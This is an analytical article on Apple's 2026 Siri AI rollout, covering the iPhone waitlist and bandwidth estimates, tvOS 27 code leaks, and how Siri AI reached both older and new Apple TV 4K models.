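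Apple says the models need up to 8 GB or up to 14 GB of space, depending on the device. That is a reasonable range around pdfu's figure, although the size of a download may differ from the space it takes up.

| Data per device | Total for 10 million devices | Average rate over one day | Average rate over seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 80 petabytes | 7.4 terabits per second | 1.1 terabits per second |
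| 10 GB | 100 petabytes | 9.3 terabits per second | 1.3 terabits per second |
| 14 GB | 140 petabytes | 13.0 terabits per second | 1.9 terabits per second |

The number of devices is invented, and Apple has not said how many joined the waitlist. With 50 million devices, every total and rate in the table would be five times as high.

Peak demand is also higher than the average, because people don't spread their downloads evenly over the day. If half of the 100 petabytes went out in four hours of the evening, the rate during those hours would be about 28 terabits per second, three times the daily average. A waitlist lets Apple avoid such peaks by choosing when to admit people.

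At 100 megabits per second, an ordinary speed for home broadband, a phone can download the 10 GB of models in about 13 minutes. The time a single phone needs for the download therefore does not explain a six-day wait.

There is good reason to doubt that downloads were the main problem. Everyone who wanted Siri AI first had to install iOS 27, and major iOS updates are several gigabytes. Apple offered iOS 27 without a waitlist on 14 September to all compatible iPhones, including the many older models that can't run Siri AI, so its network can evidently deliver a great deal of data at once. Still, the Siri AI models added to that traffic, and delaying some of those downloads by a few days would have eased the busiest week.

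Downloads and server requests also affect Apple's capacity differently. A device downloads the models once, apart from later updates, so that traffic falls after the first rush. Requests to Private Cloud Compute continue for as long as people use Siri AI, and they grow with each new user. If downloads were the main problem, Apple could end the waitlist once most of the eager users had their models, but if it was the servers, Apple needed either more of them or evidence that people would use Siri AI less than it had feared. The waitlist lasted about seven weeks, which fits both explanations, and Apple may well have had both problems.

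### The end of the routine waitlist

In early November, Apple stopped routinely putting people on the waitlist. Danshi Hack reported the change to the support document, dating it to 2 November in one place and 3 November in another. The old version told users to expect a wait before the download, while the new one said the download would start automatically and Apple would use the waitlist only when demand was high.

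9to5Mac reported the change on 4 November, according to Vegvari, and other sites, including Cult of Mac, followed two days later. Chawake (2026) wrote in Cult of Mac's *iPhone users no longer have to wait in line for Siri AI* that owners of eligible iPhones could now download the assistant immediately.

AppleInsider's *Siri AI waitlist is (mostly) a thing of the past* (2026) reports that the site got instant access when it tried on the morning of Friday 6 November. One test can't show that everyone got in immediately, but it corroborates the support document. "Instant access" refers only to Apple's approval, since the download and indexing still took time.

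The word "mostly" in AppleInsider's headline is accurate. Vegvari's headline says that Apple removed the waitlist, but the article warns that it may return temporarily when demand is high. According to AppleInsider, Apple's document also says that waiting times may vary, a caveat that would be unnecessary if Apple had abandoned the waitlist altogether.

Apple seems to have made the change on its own servers, because the reports linked it to the new wording of the support document and not to a new version of iOS. If so, Apple could bring the waitlist back without a software update.

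The timing suggests that Apple was no longer short of capacity. On 26 October it announced that Siri AI was available in more languages, which made the feature useful to many more people. About a week later, it dropped the routine waitlist. If Apple had been struggling to serve its English-speaking users, it would have had good reason to keep the waitlist while the new users arrived.

There appear to be no news reports of the waitlist returning between then and early December. A brief return could easily have gone unnoticed, though, because someone who waited only a few hours might have mistaken the wait for a slow download.

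## References to Siri AI in tvOS 27, June to August 2026

When Apple announced Siri AI in June, it left out the Apple TV and the HomePod smart speaker. According to iDrop News' *Is There Anything New in tvOS 27?*, the keynote omitted tvOS 27 completely, though Gizmodo's *Apple TVs Will Get tvOS 27 Later This Year* (2026) mentions a brief frame that listed a few changes, such as an updated Podcasts app.

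Some writers found it odd that the Apple TV would not get Siri AI, given a remark by David Clark, Apple's senior director of watchOS software engineering. In TechRadar's *'It’s the most convenient way to interact with Siri'*, an interview from the week after the conference, Clark said Apple wanted Siri to be "a singular and consistent experience" that felt like "one Siri". Clark was talking about the Apple Watch, and the example was a person who might ask Siri a question on the wrist or on a phone. The interview also covered five older watches that would not get Siri AI.

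Other sites broadened the remark as they repeated it. 9to5Mac's *Apple just said the thing about Siri* took it to cover every Apple product with suitable hardware. By August, T3's *Siri AI "confirmed" for Apple TV after references found in tvOS 27* (2026) cited Apple's supposed "One Siri" plan as a reason to expect the assistant on the Apple TV. Clark had not mentioned the Apple TV or the HomePod, so the interview is poor evidence of Apple's plans for them.

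Gurman's reporting offered a better explanation for why Apple did not announce Siri AI for the Apple TV in June. Bloomberg had reported that Apple was holding back a new Apple TV and a new HomePod mini until its delayed AI features were ready. iThinkDifferent's *tvOS 27 Beta 2 Code Confirms Siri AI Is Coming* (2026) quotes Gurman's view that both were in "very advanced testing" and would bring few major changes apart from the new Siri. If so, Apple could hardly have announced the feature without revealing an unreleased product.

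### Macworld's find in June

Filipe Espósito of Macworld made the first discovery. The first developer beta of tvOS 27, released on 8 June, already contained references to Apple Intelligence. The second, released on 22 June, added HomePod setup code that referred to the next-generation Siri, as Christoffel reported the next day in *tvOS 27 beta code references Siri AI for HomePod, Apple TV*. The code did not show what Siri would do on the speaker.

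The product in that setup code was the HomePod, although most headlines also named the Apple TV. MacRumors' *A Small iOS 27 Change Hints at Apple's Long-Rumored Home Hub* (2026) explains that HomePod text appears in tvOS because the speakers run a variant of it. The setup code would therefore have looked the same if Apple had put Siri AI on a HomePod but never on an Apple TV.

Espósito also looked for the Apple Intelligence code in tvOS 26 and found that most of it was missing. The Macworld article, as quoted in the Danish forum thread *Til al snak om Apple TV*, acknowledges that tvOS shares a lot of code with iOS but gives this difference from tvOS 26 as the reason to take the references seriously. The betas also mentioned the N1, Apple's own Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip, which only iOS had referred to before. No Apple TV or HomePod on sale had one.

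Espósito wrote that the code "suggests" Apple was preparing its home software for Siri AI. iThinkDifferent's headline changed "suggests" to "confirms". MacDailyNews' *tvOS 27 beta leaks strong evidence* (2026) went further, stating that future HomePods and Apple TVs "will support" the new Siri.

### The case for buying a new box

Christoffel's *tvOS 27 could push you to upgrade to new Apple TV 4K* (9to5Mac, 14 August) gave owners two reasons to replace their devices that autumn. Siri AI and other rumoured AI features would probably need the new model. tvOS 27 would also drop support for the Apple TV HD and the first Apple TV 4K, which date from 2015 and 2017 according to Tom's Guide's *tvOS 27 cuts off two Apple TV devices* (2026).

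Only the loss of support was certain, and it did not affect people with the 2021 or 2022 model. For others, it was a weak reason to upgrade, because a box that can't install tvOS 27 can still run its old software, and most of the announced changes were small. Siri AI might have made an upgrade worthwhile, so the argument for upgrading depended on a product and a feature that Apple had not announced. In the top comment under the article, which had 50 likes, a reader objected that nobody yet knew what the new model would offer.

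Christoffel was recommending the next Apple TV 4K, but anyone who bought an Apple TV 4K that week would have got the 2022 model.

### The Siri entry in the tvOS simulator

Four days later, on 18 August, Christoffel reported new evidence in 9to5Mac's *tvOS 27 to add Siri AI for Apple TV 4K*. It came from the simulated Apple TV that developers can run on a Mac with Device Hub, a tool they open through Xcode, Apple's programming software. According to the article, the simulator's list of apps for tvOS 27 included an entry called Siri, with the identifier `com.apple.campo`. The list for tvOS 26 had no such entry.

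Earlier reports had given Apple's code name for the new Siri as Campos, one letter longer than the name in the identifier. The identifier therefore points specifically to Siri AI rather than to an ordinary update to the old assistant.

When Christoffel tried to open the app, the simulator returned an error that listed the reason as "Disabled" and the app as "not enabled". Apple could have switched the feature off until launch, or the app could have had no working version for Apple TV. The entry also did not prove that the television would have a separate Siri app because, as Christoffel pointed out, the list includes system functions as well as apps that people open themselves.

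The "new leak" of 18 August in the article's headline is almost certainly 9to5Mac's own find, and the site deserves the credit. The article names no outside finder and describes the comparison and the failed attempt to open the app as the site's own work. In June, by contrast, Christoffel had named Espósito and linked to Macworld. Other sites also credit 9to5Mac or its writer. MacDailyNews' *tvOS 27 leak points to Siri AI coming to Apple TV 4K* (2026) credits Christoffel, and T3 credits 9to5Mac.

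It is less clear which beta first contained the entry. eWeek's *Apple TV 4K Rumors Point to A17 Pro* (2026) places it in beta 6, which MacRumors' *Apple Seeds tvOS 27 Beta 6 to Developers* (2026) dates to 17 August. Christoffel's article compares tvOS 27 with tvOS 26 and doesn't give a beta number, so the entry might have gone unnoticed since June. Comparing the betas with one another would have shown whether Apple added it late in testing, and a late addition would have been a better sign of a launch that autumn.

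The simulator also runs on a Mac, so the entry did not show which Apple TV models could run Siri AI. 9to5Mac noted that it did not confirm support on existing models, but thought Siri AI would very likely be a main selling point of the new Apple TV.

### The Home app menu

In a second August find, the X account Apple Home Authority noticed an "Apple Intelligence Report" menu for the Apple TV and HomePod in Home, the iOS 27 app for managing smart home devices. Christoffel covered the find on 26 August in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 reveals Apple TV 4K, HomePod may get powerful new features*, and credited the account.

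The menu appeared only if the Apple TV or HomePod was running the new beta, even if the iPhone already had iOS 27. On the iPhone, a report of the same name lists requests that the phone has sent to Private Cloud Compute. The Home app version presumably had a similar purpose, which suggests that the Apple TV and HomePod would also send requests there.

This was the first find to connect Apple Intelligence explicitly with the Apple TV, but the menu's name does not include "Siri", so Apple could have been planning some other AI feature for the device.

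### Code shared with the iPhone

All of these references might have reached tvOS with code written for the iPhone, even if Apple has no related Apple TV product planned. Espósito's comparison is a good test of that explanation for the Apple Intelligence code. iOS 26 already had Apple Intelligence, so if code sharing were the only cause, most of that code should have been in tvOS 26 too. Apple might have since reorganised its software so that the shared parts now need the AI code, but that requires an extra assumption.

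9to5Mac's comparison looks similar but is much weaker. Siri AI was new in iOS 27, so nobody would expect to find `com.apple.campo` in tvOS 26, whether or not Apple planned to bring the assistant to the television. It would have been more useful to check whether the tvOS 27 list also included other new iPhone features that make no sense on a television. If it did, the Siri entry could easily have been included by mistake too.

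Whoever wrote the HomePod setup code must have had a HomePod with the new Siri in mind, so accidental sharing is a poor explanation for it. The same is true of the Home app menu. By late August, it was therefore likely that Apple had AI plans for its home devices. The case for an Apple TV with Siri AI specifically still relied heavily on Gurman.

### An unreleased Apple TV

Most writers concluded, with good reason, that the references were meant for a new box. Besides Gurman's reports, code found in August 2025 had pointed to a future Apple TV with the A17 Pro, a chip that supports Apple Intelligence. eWeek noted that the model on sale used the older A15, which does not. MacDailyNews added that this model had only 4 GB of memory and argued that Siri AI depended too heavily on local processing to work on it.

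The references to the N1 chip also fit a new Apple TV box, but other products could explain them. iThinkDifferent reported that the next HomePod mini was expected to have the N1 too, and that a rumoured home hub with a 7-inch screen would run a version of tvOS.

The evidence for a new Apple TV was strong by the standards of product rumours, but it did not show that Siri AI would work only on that model. Nothing in the code ruled out Apple launching the feature with a new model and also bringing it to older ones.

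### Boxes already sold

Christoffel thought support for existing devices "less likely" but possible, and T3 and eWeek left the question open. Apple did bring Siri AI to the 2021 and 2022 models in November.

There was already a fair argument in August that the Apple TV could support Siri AI. The Apple Watch has a much less powerful chip than any recent iPhone, yet it can use Siri AI when paired with a compatible iPhone, so a device evidently doesn't have to run the larger models itself. An Apple TV is nearly always connected to the internet, so it might pass requests to a nearby iPhone or directly to Apple's servers.

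Rumours about the HomePod mini also suggested that the A15 could run Siri AI on the Apple TV. The new HomePod mini was expected to use the S9, an Apple Watch chip. If Apple thought a watch chip was enough for Siri AI on a speaker, it is hard to see why the A15, a more powerful phone chip, would be too slow for it on a television. People who expected both an S9 HomePod mini with Siri AI and an Apple TV that needed an A17 Pro to run it don't seem to have noticed the tension between the two.

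The comparison with the watch has limits. Five older watches did not get the new features, even though they could have been paired with a capable iPhone. Cait Dooley, who works on product marketing for the Apple Watch, told TechRadar that the features worked best with the processing power of the later models, so Apple was willing to exclude devices because of their chips even when they rely on a phone. A watch also belongs to one person, whereas a whole household may share a television. eWeek pointed out that Apple would have to decide whose messages, photos and accounts the assistant could use. A new Apple TV would have the same problem, so this was a reason to expect difficulties with Siri AI on any television, not just on existing models.

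The Home app menu gave this reading some direct support, since testers were running the beta on boxes Apple had already sold. But they had no others to try, and Apple may have tied the menu to the tvOS version regardless of model.

### What would have settled it

The most useful discovery would have been the rule for which devices can turn on Siri AI. Apple gives each hardware model an identifier, which software often checks before offering a feature. If the rule had listed the identifiers of the 2021 and 2022 Apple TVs, that would have been strong evidence that Apple meant to support them. Finding only an unfamiliar Apple TV identifier would have suggested new hardware, although Apple could have added the older models later.

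Siri AI support on older Apple TVs would also have looked much more plausible if tvOS had contained code to pass a question to an iPhone, or to send it to Private Cloud Compute when no on-device model was present. Code to download a model too large for 4 GB of memory would have made support less plausible.

To rule out shared code, inspectors needed text that only made sense on a television, such as a prompt to hold down the remote's Siri button and ask the new assistant about a film. A working demonstration on a 2022 Apple TV would have been stronger evidence than any code or text, but a failed one would have meant little, because Apple can keep a finished feature switched off until launch. The August reports described no such rule, request code, television prompt or demonstration.

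## How Siri AI reached Apple TV, October to November 2026

Apple released tvOS 27 in September without Siri AI. The best evidence for this is that on 13 October the company announced the assistant as a new feature for Apple TV and promised it to owners of existing boxes in a later update, tvOS 27.2. The September software may still have contained the disabled Siri entry that 9to5Mac had found in August, but owners could not use it. T3 had expected Siri AI to arrive with tvOS 27 in September, about two months too early.

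### New evidence in the code

The first new clue about the hardware came on 8 September, when MacRumors' *Next Apple TV's Chip Revealed in Latest Leak* (2026) reported that Aaron Perris, a contributor to the site, had found evidence of the next Apple TV's chip in Apple's code. The box's model identifier pointed to the A19 generation, meaning either the A19 or the A19 Pro. From this, MacRumors inferred that the box would have 8 GB or 12 GB of memory, up from 4 GB in the 2022 model.

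Both inferences were right. The new box has an A19 chip and, according to Adorno (2026) in *Your Apple TV 4K Just Got An Unexpected Big Upgrade*, 8 GB of memory. In August, eWeek had discussed the A17 Pro as the likely chip, which proved wrong. Later that month, 9to5Mac gave a good reason to doubt it: the A17 Pro and A18 rumours mostly dated from before Siri AI. 9to5Mac said an A19 or A20 would be no surprise.

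On October 5, AppleInsider's *Siri AI & Smart Replies coming to Apple TV 4K* (2026) reported that a beta of tvOS 27.2 contained references to Apple's foundation models, the AI models behind Apple Intelligence. It also reported signs of Smart Replies, a feature that suggests short answers to messages and emails. A day later, *tvOS 27.2 beta hints at Siri AI coming to new Apple TV* (Chawake, 2026) described an Apple Intelligence setting and a new Siri messaging framework found in the third beta.

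The setting was the most useful of these, and better evidence than the Siri entry in the simulator. A stray name can arrive with code shared from the iPhone, but someone has to decide where a setting goes in the Apple TV's menus and what changes when a viewer turns it on. Apple probably wouldn't do that work for a device that was never going to have the feature. Still, a setting in the code isn't necessarily visible to testers, and Apple could have removed it before release.

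The other references were harder to interpret. People don't answer much email on a television, so Smart Replies may well have come along with shared code. The mention of foundation models could fit an Apple TV that runs the models itself or one that relies on a phone or a server. The "messaging" framework, a package of code that other parts of the system can use, might handle text messages or the data that devices send each other.

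The testers were running these betas on the 2021 and 2022 Apple TV models, the only compatible boxes Apple had sold, so a setting in the software was not by itself evidence of new hardware. Both sites nevertheless connected the finds with a new Apple TV. A week later, Apple announced that the 2021 and 2022 models would get Siri AI too.

### The announcement of 13 October

Apple (2026) announced a fourth-generation Apple TV 4K "supercharged by Siri AI". Pre-orders opened that day, and the box went on sale on 13 November at $299 in the United States. Apple said the A19 chip's processor was up to 50 percent faster than the previous model's and its graphics up to twice as fast. The box's three far-field microphones can pick up a voice from across the room, so viewers can talk to Siri without the remote.

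The new box was part of a set of home products. Apple also announced Siri AI for the HomePod mini 2, a new version of its small speaker, and for HomeView, a smart display.

Christoffel (2026), in *Siri AI coming to older Apple TV 4K models, here’s what’s compatible*, quoted fine print that listed Siri AI as a beta on "Apple TV 4K (2nd generation or later)". The second generation dates from 2021, as Bonk (2026) noted in *Some older Apple TV models are also getting Siri AI*. Christoffel acknowledged that the earlier expectation that Siri AI would require the new hardware seemed to be wrong. AppleInsider's *That five-year-old Apple TV 4K is getting Siri AI* (2026) pointed out that owners of the older boxes would get the assistant without spending $299.

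Some coverage confused the two meanings of "beta". Charlton (2026), in *Older Apple TV 4K Models to Gain Apple Intelligence and Siri AI*, wrote that the older models would gain Siri AI "in beta with tvOS 27.2", which describes an unfinished feature in a finished update. Quintet (2026), in *Your Older Apple TV 4K Gets Siri AI in Canada Too*, wrote that it would come through the tvOS 27.2 beta, and Adorno suggested that owners could preview it by installing that beta. Charlton's version fits better with what happened, since most owners got Siri AI in a finished update with the feature still labelled a beta.

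### One version late

tvOS 27.2 reached the public in late October. A preview by Christoffel (2026), *tvOS 27.2 adds three new features to your Apple TV 4K*, began with an option to shuffle screen savers of different kinds and support for sign language in the Apple TV app. Siri AI on the older boxes had to wait for the next update.

On 3 November, Apple released a separate build of tvOS 27.2 for the new Apple TV 4K, ten days before anyone could buy one. A build is one compiled copy of the software, so two Apple TVs can both run version 27.2 but have different features. Chawake (2026) wrote in *Apple ships new tvOS 27.2 build for upcoming Apple TV 4K* that this build might enable Siri AI.

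Older Apple TV 4K models got Siri AI on 13 November, the day the new model went on sale. Apple first added them to its support page on Siri AI's requirements, as AppleInsider's *Siri AI is coming to Apple TV 4K, including models from 2021* (2026) reported. The page listed the required version as tvOS 27.2.1, which was not yet out. That afternoon, Velasco (2026) wrote in *Buying A $299 Apple TV 4K For Siri AI?* that Apple had given no release date for the update but that it would probably come soon. Apple released it within hours, and later that day Hardy (2026) told owners to install it in *Update your Apple TV 4K now to add Siri AI*.

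The delay from 27.2 to 27.2.1 lasted less than three weeks. Apple may have wanted Siri AI to launch on all its Apple TV boxes on the same day, or it may have needed more time to finish the work.

Tsai (2026), in *tvOS 27.2.1*, quotes a MacRumors report that the update is available for every Apple TV 4K that supports tvOS 27. Tom's Guide had reported in June that tvOS 27 would drop the two oldest models, so every Apple TV that can run tvOS 27 can also run Siri AI, if its owner meets the other conditions.

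| Model | Year | Runs tvOS 27 | Siri AI | Hands-free Siri AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple TV HD | 2015 | No | No | No |
| Apple TV 4K, 1st generation | 2017 | No | No | No |
| Apple TV 4K, 2nd generation | 2021 | Yes | From tvOS 27.2.1 | No |
| Apple TV 4K, 3rd generation | 2022 | Yes | From tvOS 27.2.1 | No |
| Apple TV 4K, 4th generation | 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nobody could safely have predicted this from the June list of supported Apple TV models, because many iPhones that run iOS 27 can't run Siri AI.

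### The iPhone requirement

Siri AI on Apple TV requires a "Siri AI-enabled, paired device nearby", according to Apple's support page as quoted by Velasco. iTouch.hu's *tvOS 27.2.1* (2026) gives the iPhone 15 Pro or a later model as an example.

According to Quintet, the more detailed October fine print said the home owner must have an iPhone or iPad that supports Apple Intelligence and runs the latest software, with Siri AI turned on and set to a supported language. In Apple's Home app, the "home owner" is the person who set up the home in the app. Read literally, the rule would exclude a family whose home owner has an iPhone 14, even if everyone else in the house has an iPhone 17. By the time tvOS 27.2.1 came out, Apple had stopped routinely putting people on the Siri AI waitlist, so a home owner with a supported phone could usually turn the assistant on without waiting.

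Personal requests also need a paired Apple Intelligence device. With a suitable iPhone, the assistant can use a user's personal context to answer a request such as "Play the show Alinda recommended." This is the only role for the phone that Apple describes in its press release. Adorno says such a request goes to the iPhone first, and the full answer then comes back to the television.

Whether the phone helps answer other questions is less clear. While the parents are out with their phones, for example, a babysitter might ask where a series was filmed. The answer doesn't depend on anyone's messages, so the press release gives no reason for the request to fail, but the support page's condition suggests that it might. eWeek had asked in August whose messages and accounts the assistant should use on a shared television, and the conditions also leave part of that question open.

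A household without a suitable iPhone or iPad can still install tvOS 27.2.1. It presumably keeps the old Siri.

At launch, Siri AI on Apple TV worked only in English and in eight countries: the United States, Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand, Singapore, South Africa and the United Kingdom. No EU country is on the list, and adding one would not have been enough to make Siri AI work there, because Apple does not offer it on iPhones or iPads in the EU, so nobody there could meet the home owner condition.

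The Apple Watch depends on a nearby iPhone in much the same way. That comparison had been the best argument in August that older Apple TVs would get Siri AI, and the 2022 model did get it, although MacDailyNews had thought 4 GB of memory too little. Either the assistant needs less memory on an Apple TV than MacDailyNews assumed, or much of the processing happens elsewhere.

### What Siri AI does on a television

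Most of Apple's examples are about finding something to watch. A viewer can ask which Apple TV shows won Emmy Awards that year and get a full screen of posters, with follow-up suggestions such as "More award-winning comedies". During a programme, answers appear in a small overlay so that the picture stays visible. Apple's examples of questions to ask then include where *Pluribus* was filmed and whether a show is suitable for a 15-year-old.

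Apple's notes for the update also list improved search and personal context (Levytam, 2026, *tvOS 27.2.1 Release Notes*). Adorno adds that viewers can ask about a podcast they have listened to before. The Apple TV does not get Genmoji (custom emoji), Image Playground, the Writing Tools or Safari's AI features, which Adorno thought would make little sense there. In October, Adorno was unsure whether Apple would limit the assistant on Apple TV to entertainment and Apple's own services. On a phone, it can also split a bill or add a calendar event.

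Early opinions of the finished feature are scarce. Steven Aquino, a blogger whom Tsai quotes, loved the white-on-black design and found the text easy to read on a 77-inch screen, but his comments give little indication of how good Siri's answers are.

### What the new box adds

In August, 9to5Mac had correctly assumed that Siri AI would come to Apple TV that autumn, but wrongly assumed that it would be exclusive to unreleased hardware. Later that month, the site wrote more cautiously that the assistant was "likely only on new hardware". eWeek and T3 had rightly left the question open.

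The mistake was understandable, because Apple used Siri AI to sell its new Apple TV box. In June, Cult of Mac had suggested that the next Apple TV could bring the chip upgrade needed for Siri AI. Apple upgraded the chip, but Siri AI on Apple TV did not depend on it.

The difference mattered most to people deciding what to buy. In August, Christoffel recommended upgrading largely because of Siri AI, but that reason disappeared in October for anyone with a 2021 or 2022 box. Someone who ignored the rumours and bought the 2022 model in August got the assistant three months later through a free update. Owners of the two oldest boxes did need newer hardware, but not necessarily the newest model. By November they had less choice, since Velasco found that the older models were no longer readily available in shops.

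The fourth-generation box still has some advantages. Only it can take hands-free requests, through its built-in microphones, and only it can form a surround-sound system with four HomePods. It is also faster, but Velasco found no information on whether Siri AI works differently on the older boxes. Velasco thought the new model's price would be a lot harder to justify if Siri AI works much the same on all of them.

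### The HomePods left out

Apple treated its existing speakers differently from its existing television boxes. The HomePod mini 2 is the only HomePod that Adorno names among the products due to get Siri AI, which leaves out the first HomePod mini and both generations of the full-size HomePod. Apple still supports the second-generation HomePod, which works in the new four-speaker system.

Apple released HomePod Software 27.2.1 for the HomePod and HomePod mini on the same day as tvOS 27.2.1, but the update did not add Siri AI to either speaker. Siri AI was also still to come on the new HomePod mini 2, according to *Apple Releases tvOS 27.2.1 With Siri AI Alongside HomePod 27.2.1* (Levytam, 2026). The assistant reached the Apple TV first, even though the setup code that Macworld found in June had referred to the new Siri on a HomePod months before there was comparable evidence for the Apple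 TV.
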